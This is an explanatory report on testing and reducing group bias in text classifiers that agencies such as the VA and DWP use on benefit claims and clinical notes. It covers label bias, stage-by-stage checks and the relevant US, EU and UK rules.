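# Testing for and reducing bias in text classifiers used in public benefit and health decisions

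## What these classifiers do and what counts as bias

A text classifier is a computer model that reads a piece of writing and assigns it a category or a score. Email spam filters are a familiar example. Public agencies use classifiers on benefit claims, which include applications for disability pay, unemployment pay and other public benefits, and the forms and medical evidence that support them. Health services use them on clinical notes, the free text that clinicians write about a patient. An official usually still makes the decision, but the classifier affects which claims the official opens first, which skip a queue and which go to an investigator. If it makes more mistakes about one group than another, people in that group wait longer or answer more questions than they should.

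The word "claim" can refer to a billing claim or a benefit claim. In health research, "claims data" mostly means billing claims, the coded requests for payment that a hospital or doctor sends to an insurer. Bear Don't Walk, Reyes Nieva and colleagues (2022) use the phrase this way in *A scoping review of ethics considerations in clinical natural language processing*, when they describe a team that treated claims data as the most complete data available. A benefit claim comes from the person who wants the benefit, often in that person's own words. A study of bias in billing records is therefore weak evidence about how an agency's software handles disability applications.

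### From claim form to decision

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs one of the country's largest disability programs. Thomas (2026), in *VA Disability Benefits*, told a House subcommittee that it paid over $195 billion to more than 6.9 million veterans and their families in fiscal year 2025. (Thomas is chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

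Veterans start a VA claim by describing each medical condition in a text box, often in words a doctor wouldn't use. The General Services Administration's account of an earlier VA classifier gives the example "ringing in my ear", which a doctor would call tinnitus. The form comes with a medical file, much of it on scanned pages. VA uses optical character recognition to convert these pages, including handwritten notes, into text. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that a tool that searches this text cuts the evidence for a claim to ten pages on average. If the software misreads a word, the error carries through every later step.

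Nava's *Accelerating disability benefits for Veterans with AI-powered claim classification* (2026), a case study by a contractor that worked on the system, describes classification in two stages. The system looks for the veteran's phrase for a condition in a table of known terms. If it finds no match, a machine learning model predicts the category from the text. The category determines which medical exams the claim requires and which reviewers receive it. Before the model was added, the system could not classify about a quarter of conditions, and staff sorted thousands of entries a week by hand. The system now assigns a category to every condition, but Nava does not report what share of those categories are correct.

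A predicted category normally comes with a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, which is how high the score must be before the agency acts on it. Gov Law Tech's *AI-assisted Condition Mapping* describes a tool at Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs and gives the example of a veteran who types "snake bite". The tool returns a list of officially recognized conditions, each with a number from 0 to 100, say 97 for "animal envenomation" and 7 for "alcohol use disorder". With the threshold at 97, the claim goes ahead as one for animal envenomation and may qualify for a fast track, but at 98 the same words would not be enough. In the first half of 2018, before the tool, the department's online service fast-tracked 671 of 6,421 claims, about 10.5 percent. Gov Law Tech put the share at around half of initial liability claims after adjustments that December.

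Cases that fall short of a threshold usually go to a person. Service Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* describes a strict version of this rule in Canada's unemployment insurance system. Employers who report that someone has left a job can add a comment to the form, and a classifier checks whether the comment concerns the reason for leaving. The software acts only if the score clears a threshold specific to that reason, the comment broadly agrees with the code elsewhere on the form, and the text contains no extra details such as dates or dollar amounts. Otherwise an agent reads the comment, as before. *How we use advanced analytics, automation and other technologies to improve services*, from the responsible ministry, ESDC, still lists the system as in use.

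At VA, too, officials handle the last step. They weigh the evidence and assign a disability rating, a percentage that sets the monthly payment. The veteran can appeal.

### How far agencies have got

VA listed 367 uses of AI in its 2025 inventory, up from 229 in 2024 and 40 in 2023. According to MeriTalk, only 138 of the 367 were deployed, while 21 were pilots, 136 were still in development or acquisition, and 72 had been discontinued. Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* reports that 28 of the 367 concern benefits processing, and that most of those were not yet deployed. The inventory covers every type of AI, from chatbots to colonoscopy equipment, so text classifiers are only a part of it. Air Force Times reports that VA classes some uses as "high-impact", including the chatbot on its website and a tool that helps claims processors with memos about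 veterans' exposure to toxic chemicals.

Automated Decision Support, the active benefits tool that gets the most attention, retrieves information for the staff who process claims. VA says it does not intend the tool to replace them and plans to extend it to more conditions. Thomas noted in July 2026 that VA also expects generative AI to take on document intake, classification and "preliminary adjudication". The average claim takes 81 days, down from 141 in January 2025, according to VA figures reported by Government Executive (2026). It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to software, since VA's spokesman credited overtime and workload management for the shrinking backlog. Accuracy is also in dispute. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports complaints from VA employees that the tool's mistakes can lead to benefits being delayed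 or denied.

### Three kinds of model

These classifiers come in three kinds. A word-weighting model gives each word or phrase a number and adds the numbers up. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs one on about 2 million messages a month from people who receive Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. As DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* explains, the software searches each message for listed phrases, turns their weights into a probability that the message is urgent, and highlights the message in red for a case manager if the probability exceeds a threshold. A fine-tuned language model has already learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text, and developers then train it further on the agency's past cases. It can take account of context and word order. A prompted large language model receives its instructions and categories in ordinary words and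 may not have been trained on any of the agency's cases. The letter scanner in DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* is close to this last type, although its model, BART, is small by current standards. It processes about 25,000 scanned documents a day and scores whether each implies a given statement, such as that the writer is in financial hardship. Staff review the letters it flags.

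The choice of model affects what a tester can see. An auditor with access to DWP's message model could print out the weights and read them. Nobody at the Australian department could do that with the condition matcher, because the matching ran inside a proprietary Microsoft service. Models that need little or no training data pose a different problem because they can go live after very little testing. DWP's developers tried the letter scanner on at least 15 invented documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters, and checked its output by hand every day once it was running.

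Older methods have weaknesses too. *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching* describes a DWP tool that matches the conditions people type into a disability benefit form to the department's official list. According to slides on the site UKAuthority, the tool was 35 percent accurate after 735,000 cases, before the department brought in a large language model. Agents were correcting the other 65 percent themselves.

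### Four outcomes, and who pays for the errors

A yes/no prediction has four possible outcomes. A true positive is a case the model correctly flags, and a false negative is a case it should have flagged but missed. A false positive is a case it flags but should not have, and a true negative is a case it correctly leaves unflagged.

According to DWP's figures for 2024, its message model caught 79.7 percent of urgent messages, and 15.3 percent of the messages it flagged were urgent. For every 1,000 urgent messages, there were therefore about 797 true positives, 203 false negatives and 4,400 false positives. DWP expects low precision, the share of flags that are correct, because urgent messages are rare. It also says that staff eventually answer every message, so a person whose urgent message is missed waits longer but still gets a reply. These figures cover all claimants together, and a model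 with the same totals could catch 85 percent of urgent messages from one group and 60 percent from another.

Whether false positives or false negatives do the harm depends on what the flag is for. When a flag helps the person flagged, such as by prompting a quick call from a case manager or the faster decision that Social Security's quick disability model is meant to bring, the people the model misses lose out. A false positive mostly wastes some of the agency's staff time.

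In fraud detection, by contrast, false flags are the main concern. VA has a model to detect thieves who redirect a veteran's payments to their own bank account, and Thomas cites VA's estimate that one or two in every 1,000 changes of bank details are fraudulent. Among 100,000 changes, 100 to 200 would be thefts, but a model that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the honest changes would refer about 1,000 of them to investigators. Missed thefts also harm veterans, who lose money, but counting only misses would not show whether a group was unfairly receiving more than its share of false flags.

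Condition matching is more complicated because there are many categories, and a wrong match is two errors, a miss for the right condition and a false flag for another. As a result, the veteran may get the wrong exam.

*Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing* (Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes allocative harms, in which a group goes without resources or opportunities, from representational harms, in which a system perpetuates stigma or stereotypes about a group. A summary that repeats a doctor's disparaging remark about a patient would cause representational harm, even if the patient received their payment on time.

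### Three things called bias

In this field, people use "bias" for at least three different faults and often mix them up when arguing about whether a system is biased.

One source of bias is prejudice in the text itself. Clinicians may describe some patients with more doubt or less respect than others, or leave out information. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* (Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues, 2024) found nine studies of such language, four of which used software to detect it.

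Labels can also be wrong. A label is the recorded answer for a past case. The classifier learns from these labels, and developers score it against them. When labels are wrong more often for one group, or wrong in a different direction, the data have label bias. DWP acknowledges a label problem in its message model. The staff whose flags became the training data had flagged only messages with particular keywords, so an urgent message without a keyword may be labelled "not urgent". If developers score the model against labels like these, they will count its failure to flag that message as correct. This is label bias if some groups describe a crisis in words other than the keywords, which the totals cannot show.

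The remaining fault is unequal errors by the classifier itself, measured against the truth.

Each can occur alone. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women with back injuries all qualify for fast payment.

- Doctors write that the men "have" pain and that the women "claim to have" it. The labels are right, though, and the classifier relies on scan results and ignores those verbs. It misses 10 men and 10 women. Only the writing is prejudiced.
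- The notes are even-handed, but in past cases officials wrongly refused one qualifying woman in five, for reasons that left no trace in the files. Nothing in the text distinguishes women from men, so a classifier that learns from these cases still misses equal numbers of each. Only the labels are biased. (Anyone who scored the classifier against them would conclude that it was too generous to women.)
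- Notes and labels are both sound, but nearly all the training files came from men who hurt their backs in warehouses. Many of the women hurt theirs lifting patients in care homes, and their files use other words. The classifier misses 10 men and 30 women. Only the errors are unequal.

Faults are rarely so separate in real cases, because one can feed another. A doubtful note may lead an official to refuse a claim, and the refusal then becomes a label. Finding the source of a gap is still useful because, as Anadria and colleagues point out, the source of a bias helps to determine which fix is appropriate. More training files from care homes would help in the last example but would do nothing for the women whom officials wrongly refused.

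### What researchers had studied by 2022, and since

The scoping review by Bear Don't Walk and colleagues distinguished two of these faults, bias in clinical text and bias in the software that processes it, and found little research on either. They searched for papers published from 2015 to mid-2021, screened 1,162, read 268 in full and kept 22. Eight of the 22 measured bias in a model, using 13 different measures with little overlap, which makes their results hard to compare. Three of the papers gave no reason for the measure they chose, and only one explored how several fairness measures worked in practice. None mentioned involving patients in designing the research.

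The review also identified bias that arises before a model is built. One team found that stricter requirements for complete patient records left them with a dataset of patients who were older, sicker and more often female.

Anadria and colleagues repeated the review with a wider search in October 2023. They found 355 papers, of which 24 tested the fairness of software on a clinical task with patient data, and they knew of only one earlier review, the one from 2022. Some of the problems found earlier were still present. Most of the 24 studies did not explain their choice of method, and most did not report how they knew which group a patient belonged to. All the hospitals were in the United States. Most studies compared patients by gender or by race and ethnicity, and fewer by age. Studies rarely treated people with disabilities or a mental illness diagnosis as groups to protect, which is a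 problem for anyone who wants to apply this work to disability benefits.

Both reviews searched for clinical research, so they did not cover claim forms, letters to a benefits office or messages to a case manager. An agency that tests a benefits classifier today largely borrows methods that researchers developed on American hospital notes, and it has to test whether those methods work on its own files.

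## When to test: the checks due at each stage

An agency testing a classifier on its own files can find wrong labels before anyone trains a model, but it can't tell how officials will react to flags until they start seeing them. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) traces bias through five steps: choosing the problem, collecting data, defining the outcome, building the model, and planning for use after deployment. The table roughly follows that order but divides the later steps further, because an agency decides separately whether to go ahead with a pilot, with general use and with each major change.

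| Stage | Check | What it can show | What it cannot yet show | Finding that should stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of purpose | Write down what a flag leads to and who loses from each kind of error. Compare what the model will predict with what the agency needs to know. | A poor proxy, such as past cost standing in for illness | How many errors the model will make | The only recorded outcome is a proxy that understates need in one group |
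| Data and labels | Count the cases in each group. Ask reviewers to judge a sample afresh without seeing the old decisions. | Missing groups; labels that are wrong more often for one group | Whether a model will learn the fault | Reviewers overturn far more decisions in one group, and nobody can correct the rest |
| First prototype | Count errors by group on cases kept out of training. Change names and pronouns. Read the errors. | Very large gaps; reliance on group markers | Small gaps; the error rates of the final model | A large gap that comes from the labels or the purpose |
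| Before deployment | Test the final version, at its real threshold, on recent files it has never processed. | Error rates by group for the version going live | How staff will use the flags | A gap above the limit the agency set beforehand |
| Pilot | Compare waiting times and decisions by group with the old process. Check a random sample of unflagged cases. | Whether staff treat flags differently by group; cases the model missed | Rare harms and slow changes | One group does worse than it did under the old process |
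| Live use | Repeat the error counts on a fixed schedule. Track appeals. | Drift | The cause of a change; harm to people who never appeal | A gap that passes the limit and persists on a second sample |
| Major change | Run the old and new versions on the same recent cases. | Whether the change widened a gap | How staff will react to the new output | The new version puts a group over the limit |

The agency needs to set its limit on the group gap before it has any results, because a team that already knows its gap is 6 percentage points will tend to justify a limit of 7. None of the US, EU or UK rules on testing sets a number, so the agency has to choose one and defend it. "Stop" here usually means going back to the stage where the fault arose rather than abandoning the project. For live systems, it also means returning the affected cases to staff in the meantime.

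### The case for early checks

The best reason to check early is that tuning a classifier cannot correct wrong labels. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men all qualified for a benefit, but officials refused 200 of the women and 50 of the men. Suppose also that the refused files have something in common that a classifier can learn to recognize, such as chronic pain with no scan to explain it. If the classifier reproduces the officials' decisions perfectly, developers who use those decisions as labels will find no false negatives in either group. But because everyone qualified, its actual false negative rate is 20 percent for women and 5 percent for men.

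Tuning would not reveal this, because it fits the model to the labels. If the developers adjusted the model to flag one of the 200 women, their test would count her as a new false positive. Someone has to reopen the files and judge them afresh, and can do so before there is a model to test.

Bias discovered late is also harder to act on. By the week before launch, an agency may have paid a contractor, trained staff and announced a date, so it will be tempted to adjust the threshold and go ahead. Adjustments like this sometimes fail. For example, recalibration did not fix one classifier for alcohol use.

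### The case against, and what to check on a prototype

Early tests usually involve few people, so even a large gap in error rates between groups may be due to chance. Suppose a prototype misses 40 of 400 qualifying people in a large group and 8 of 40 in a small one, giving false negative rates of 10 and 20 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 7 to 13 percent for the large group and 10 to 35 percent for the small one. These overlap, so the data don't settle whether there is a gap. With 400 people in the small group and the same 20 percent rate, its interval would narrow to about 16 to 24 percent, and the gap would be clear.

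Finding 400 people who should have been flagged takes a lot of work. The false negative rate counts only these people, so if one claimant in ten qualifies, the agency needs about 4,000 files from that group. If it also wants a reviewer to check the labels of the 400, that will take 200 hours at half an hour each. The results may soon be out of date, since developers will probably retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or move its threshold before launch.

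These objections apply to some checks more than others. What a team learns about its purpose, its labels and the people in its files remains true whichever model it ends up using, so that work is worth doing first. On the prototype, the checks worth doing are those that take little work and can expose a large fault. Someone can read a few dozen errors in an afternoon, and changing names and pronouns in existing files needs no new labels. Counting misses by group is also worthwhile, even with 40 people, provided nobody treats a small difference as a finding or a lack of difference as a pass. If the prototype had missed 20 of the 40, the interval for its miss rate would have run from about 35 to 65 percent, and the team would have had good reason to stop.

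Precise thresholds and calibration by group can wait for the final version, except when the classifier is a prompted large language model. Such a model can go from first trial to daily use within weeks, with little more than a change to the prompt's wording, so the prototype may be nearly the final version. In that case, the team should run the full pre-deployment test straight away and repeat it whenever the supplier replaces the underlying model.

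### What US federal agencies must do

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, is the main rule on when federal agencies must test AI. It is a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate. Its testing duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. The memo presumes that AI is high-impact if it is used to adjudicate requests for critical federal benefits, determine continued eligibility or detect fraud. The same presumption covers health care uses such as diagnosis, risk assessment and the allocation of care in public insurance.

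Having a person make the final decision does not exempt a system. But the words "principal basis" leave it unclear whether a classifier that only sorts a queue is covered. An agency could argue that the official decides on the evidence and would reach the same answer in whatever order the claims came. Claimants at the back of the queue would reply that a delay of months is itself a significant effect. If an agency decides that a use in one of the presumed categories is not high-impact, it must give its chief AI officer written reasons and publish a summary.

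For high-impact uses, the memo requires agencies to run tests before deployment that reflect expected real-world outcomes. An agency that cannot inspect a supplier's model must test it another way, such as by sending it test cases and recording the output. That would be the only option for a matching service as closed as the one at Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs. AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an archive copy of the same memo, also advises agencies to test purchased AI in real-world conditions and make sure that suppliers have not trained it on the test data.

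The agency must also complete an impact assessment before deployment that sets out the system's purpose, the quality of its data and its possible effects on civil rights. The data summary must describe any information about legally protected classes. Someone inside the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

After launch, the agency must monitor for harm and for changes in the system or its data. It must also set out how it will reassess the system after a "significant modification", meaning a change that alters the system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. A new model version could meet that definition, and so could using an existing classifier for a new benefit without changing its code.

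None of these practices specifically requires error rates by group. An agency could describe the race and sex data in its files, report overall accuracy and list discrimination as a possible impact without ever comparing error rates between groups. M-24-10, the Biden administration's March 2024 memo, explicitly required agencies to test AI that affects rights for significant disparities in performance across demographic groups. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the memo's replacement kept much of the rest but dropped the emphasis on algorithmic bias and merged the separate categories for safety and rights.

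### Pilots and systems "in early testing"

M-25-21 exempts pilots from its minimum practices on four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The chief AI officer must certify it, and the agency must track the certification centrally. People who may interact with the system must be able to opt in and out where possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable.

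The phrase "in early testing", which an agency may use to describe a system, has no meaning under the memo. If developers are running the system on closed files and nobody's claim depends on the output, it is still in development, and the pre-deployment test is not yet due. If the system scores a few hundred real claims over three months, it is a pilot, and somebody should be able to produce the certificate. If it scores every incoming claim and has no end date, it is hard to see how it could qualify for the exemption.

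When an agency says a benefits classifier is in early testing, the useful questions are whether it affects live claims, how many, until when, and who certified it. A pilot can harm claimants. If 200 of the 2,000 claims in a trial deserve a fast track, a classifier with a 20 percent false negative rate would miss 40 of them and leave those people waiting. They may not have had a real chance to opt out, since many claimants won't know that software reads their forms.

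Many of the uses in VA's 2025 inventory were still at these early stages, so even the high-impact ones among them would not yet have had to follow the full set of practices.

An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a practice for a specific system after finding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year, and the agency must report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

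### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document the practices for their high-impact uses or stop using the software. FedScoop contacted 28 of them for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. VA said it had complied, and its updated inventory had entries in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses. VA had moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, which took them outside the requirements.

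Those four moves could mean that the rule worked, if VA withdrew software it had not tested properly. They would be less reassuring if staff kept using any of that software under a different label. FedScoop did not identify the four uses, so it's unclear whether any of them handled benefit claims. The 90 completed entries also don't show whether VA's systems treat groups equally, because the practices do not require comparing results between groups.

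Other agencies reclassified systems instead. The Environmental Protection Agency relabeled a records management system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same for two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. This may be reasonable, since a general office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone. But reclassification removes every required practice, while a waiver can remove just one. The only waiver in use that FedScoop described was also at the Department of Energy, which had waived independent review for a document search tool.

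Some agencies filed incomplete entries. NASA had not finished an independent review of its one high-impact use, and the State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which runs Medicare, was among the agencies that had neither posted an updated inventory nor replied to FedScoop.

### US health and civil rights rules

M-25-21 applies to federal agencies. Hospitals, insurers and state programs that receive federal health money are covered by a separate rule, 45 CFR 92.210, issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It prohibits discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that these include both software and non-automated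 tools such as triage flowcharts. The prohibition took effect on May 1, 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025).

The rule sets no date for testing. As reproduced by CustomsMobile (2024), it gives providers an "ongoing duty" to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose input variables measure a protected trait, and then reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. This duty fits a risk calculator with a field for race better than a text classifier. A clinical note may describe "a 72-year-old woman" without any field for age or sex, and it is debatable whether that phrase is an input variable. Software that sorts disability claims probably falls outside the rule, even if it processes the same notes, because it does not support clinical decisions.

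The rule is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation that dealt with gender identity, and the notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list 92.210 among them. HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the remaining protections, but it is uncertain how actively it will do so for software. In spring 2025 the American College of Radiology cited a reorganization at HHS and the removal of compliance resources from its website as reasons for doubt.

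The law on disparate impact has changed more. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group more than another, even if no one intended it, and unequal error rates in a classifier usually fit this definition. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, and agencies' regulations under it used to cover disparate impact. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations in December 2025, and HHS did the same in July 2026. VA proposed a matching change in June 2026 (Hatch, 2026, *VA Proposes to End Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*). The proposal covers organizations that VA funds, not VA's own handling of claims.

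If a hospital's classifier misses twice as many Black patients as white patients, that gap alone no longer breaches the HHS regulations under Title VI. HHS argues that the provisions it removed encouraged "racial balancing". It will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination, so test results by group still have some legal importance. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that a 2001 Supreme Court decision already prevented private individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI, and that they now cannot rely on HHS to act either. The change does not affect other statutes, and Title VI never covered sex, age or disability.

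### The EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act sets out more detailed testing duties, but those for high-risk systems do not apply yet. These systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services. The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, delayed them because technical standards and national oversight bodies were running late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new date as December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including benefits systems. For AI built into certain regulated products, the date is August 2028.

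Public authorities may have even longer. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* gives August 2, 2030 as the deadline for adapting high-risk systems intended for their use. Under the Act's transitional rules, this extra time covers systems already in service when the high-risk duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. A benefits office that launched a classifier in January 2027 and made no significant change to its design could run it for more than three and a half years before those duties applied.

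When they do apply, they will cover earlier stages of development than M-25-21 does. Providers will have to check their data for bias and take steps to prevent and correct it, so a check will be due at the second stage in the table. The 2026 regulation also lets more organizations process sensitive personal data to look for bias, under strict safeguards.

In Britain the main duty comes from section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Courts have held that an authority must do this before it adopts a policy and keep doing it afterward. In *Bridges* (2020) the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the supplier's commercial secrecy as an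 excuse. The same reasoning should apply to a text classifier at DWP, although the law does not specify which test to run or how large a gap is acceptable.

### How often researchers report these checks

Published research offers few examples to follow. Bleuze and colleagues reviewed 201 papers from 2019 to 2024 that used language models to predict mental health conditions from text. Of these, 187 reported standard measures such as accuracy or precision, but only 5 discussed fairness between groups, and only some of those gave separate results by group.

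The papers discussed some stages much more than others. Data collection came up in 107 papers, often because one label was much rarer than the other. Defining the outcome, the stage where label bias arises, came up in 45, and what happens after deployment came up in 31. Only 17 papers stated that trained clinicians had supplied the labels. Another 137 either used their own method, such as searching for keywords, or did not explain how they decided who had the condition.

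These were research systems. Two-thirds of the papers used social media posts, only 10 used electronic health records, and the reviewers knew of none whose system had reached routine care. An agency may well run tests it never publishes. But readers often cannot reconstruct the results missing from these papers, because 158 of the 201 gave no demographic information about the people whose words they used.

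## Checking the labels and the text before training

Developers use agency records as labels because they are plentiful and cheap, and because nobody keeps a list of the people who truly qualify for a benefit or are truly ill. These records show what somebody did, such as an examiner refusing a benefit claim, a hospital putting a code on a bill, or an insurer paying a certain amount. They depend on more than need, since before an examiner can approve a claim, the person has to apply, find a doctor who will document the condition, and pursue the claim until there is a decision. If one group finds any of these steps harder, its labels will be wrong more often.

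*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* suggests asking whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' health outcomes or needs. Developers can check this by tracing each label back to the event that created it and asking who might be missing. For example, a developer who labels every claim without an approval as "does not qualify" will also give that label to people who gave up halfway through their claims.

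Labels can also overstate need. *Predictably unequal* gives the example of thyroid and breast cancer, which doctors find more often when they screen more. Recorded rates are therefore inflated in affluent communities, where people get more screening. A model trained on those diagnoses could direct even more screening to these communities, and the extra screening would find more cancers there.

### When cost stood in for illness

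The best-known case of label bias in health care involves billing claims. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial tool that picks patients for high-risk care management, a program that offers extra nursing attention and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had the tool's inputs and scores, and later health records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at one large academic hospital.

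The tool used the previous year's billing claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, and did not use race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 percent more than the white patients' average of 3.8. This gap arose because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. When the researchers simulated a tool without the gap in illness, by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7 to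 46.5 percent.

A developer who checked the tool against its own label would have found little wrong. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so the tool predicted cost about equally well for both. The researchers found the bias only when they used a separate measure of illness.

They then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. This table shows who and what fell within the top 3 percent of each model's scores.

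| Label | Black share of the top 3 percent | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

An insurer that mainly wants to find expensive patients could defend predicting total cost, the label in the first row, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice. But they note that these programs work mostly by preventing medical crises, and may increase spending on primary care. Predicting avoidable cost fits that purpose better, and the model that did so selected about 50% more Black patients than the total-cost model.

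Doctors' judgment did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each score band, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, with the same model inputs and training process.

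A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition appears in the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. In this case, physical measurements agreed with the count. Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. The tool did not read text, but a text classifier trained to predict cost from clinical notes would have the same problem.

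### Codes that nobody entered

Billing codes can miss most of the patients who have a condition, even though they look like diagnoses and so make tempting labels. *From admission to discharge* (Klug, Beckh and colleagues, 2024) reports that fewer than 29 percent of patients whom clinicians identify as having acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, have the matching code in their record. A developer who used the code as a label would mark at least seven in ten of these patients as not having the condition.

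The share of acute kidney injury cases that diagnosis codes catch varies widely between hospitals and countries. *Optimizing administrative datasets to examine acute kidney injury* cites a review of American and Canadian data from 1987 to 2004, in which the codes caught between 15 and 81 percent of cases, with a median of 29 percent. *Validation of Recorded Diagnoses of Acute Kidney Injury Among Surgical Patients* found that the codes caught only 4.1 percent of the cases that blood tests revealed among Japanese surgical patients. In both, the codes rarely appeared for patients without the condition.

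Staff sometimes recognize an illness but don't record a code for it. *The impact of documentation of severe acute kidney injury on mortality* reports a review of 194 charts of patients with kidney injury. Clinicians had recognized the injury in about 75 percent, but only 51 percent had a code. This is one reason to take labels from the notes or laboratory results where possible.

If codes are missing equally often in every group, the labels are poor but not biased between groups. But *Identifying acute kidney injury in children* cites research on adults in which hospitals were less likely to code acute kidney injury in women, younger patients, and South Asian or Black patients.

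Label error rates can also differ between groups when coders treat everyone alike. In the German hospitals studied in *Acute kidney injury and its progression in hospitalized patients*, the diagnosis code was missing in 68.1 percent of the mildest cases and 22.3 percent of the most severe. Suppose one group of 100 patients has 80 mild and 20 severe cases, and another has 40 mild and 60 severe. At those rates, about 59 patients in the first group and 41 in the second would be wrongly labeled because they lacked a code.

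### When a classifier copies past examiners

Past decisions on benefit claims are harder to check than billing codes because no measurement like a blood test can show who was entitled to a benefit. A classifier that copies examiners' decisions, including their wrong refusals, will get a perfect score when tested against those decisions, as in the previous section's example of 1,000 women and 1,000 men. In the smaller example below, 100 people in each of two groups qualify for a disability benefit, and the classifier again copies every decision.

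| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who qualify | 100 | 100 |
| Approved by examiners | 90 | 70 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | 70 |
| False negative rate against the labels | 0% | 0% |
| False negative rate against actual entitlement | 10% | 30% |

Biased labels can also lead an agency to reject the better of two classifiers. Suppose a second classifier flags the same 70 people in group B plus 20 of the 30 whom examiners wrongly refused. This cuts the actual false negative rate from 30 to 10 percent. But under the biased labels, those 20 people count as false positives, so the second classifier's measured precision in group B is 78 percent (70 out of 90), compared with 100 percent for the first.

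### Getting a second judgment

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups comes from biased labels or from a real difference in health. More data of the same kind won't settle this, so someone has to obtain a second judgment that doesn't depend on the original label.

The most direct way to check the labels is blind re-review, in which experienced examiners judge a random sample of old files from each group without seeing the original decision or any score. The sample should include approvals as well as refusals, since the original examiners may have been too generous to one group.

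Suppose that 200 people in each group applied, including the 100 who qualified, and that examiners approved nobody who did not qualify. They refused 110 people in group A, 10 of them wrongly, and 130 in group B, 30 of them wrongly. Reviewers would therefore overturn about 9 percent of refusals in group A and 23 percent in group B. With 300 refused files from each group, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be about 6 to 13 percent and 19 to 28 percent, which is enough to establish a gap. At half an hour per file, reviewing all 600 files would take 300 hours.

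The overturn rates are shares of the people refused, while false negative rates are shares of the people who qualify. To convert an overturn rate to a false negative rate, the agency multiplies it by the number of refusals and divides by the number of people who qualify. In group B, 23 percent of the 130 refusals is about 30 people, and 30 of the 100 who qualify gives the 30 percent in the table.

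A serious weakness of re-review is that reviewers read the same file as the original examiner. If a doctor wrote that the claimant was exaggerating, or never ordered a scan, the reviewers may repeat the examiner's mistake. For a smaller sample of cases, the agency can ask for new evidence, such as another medical exam, and see whether the decision changes.

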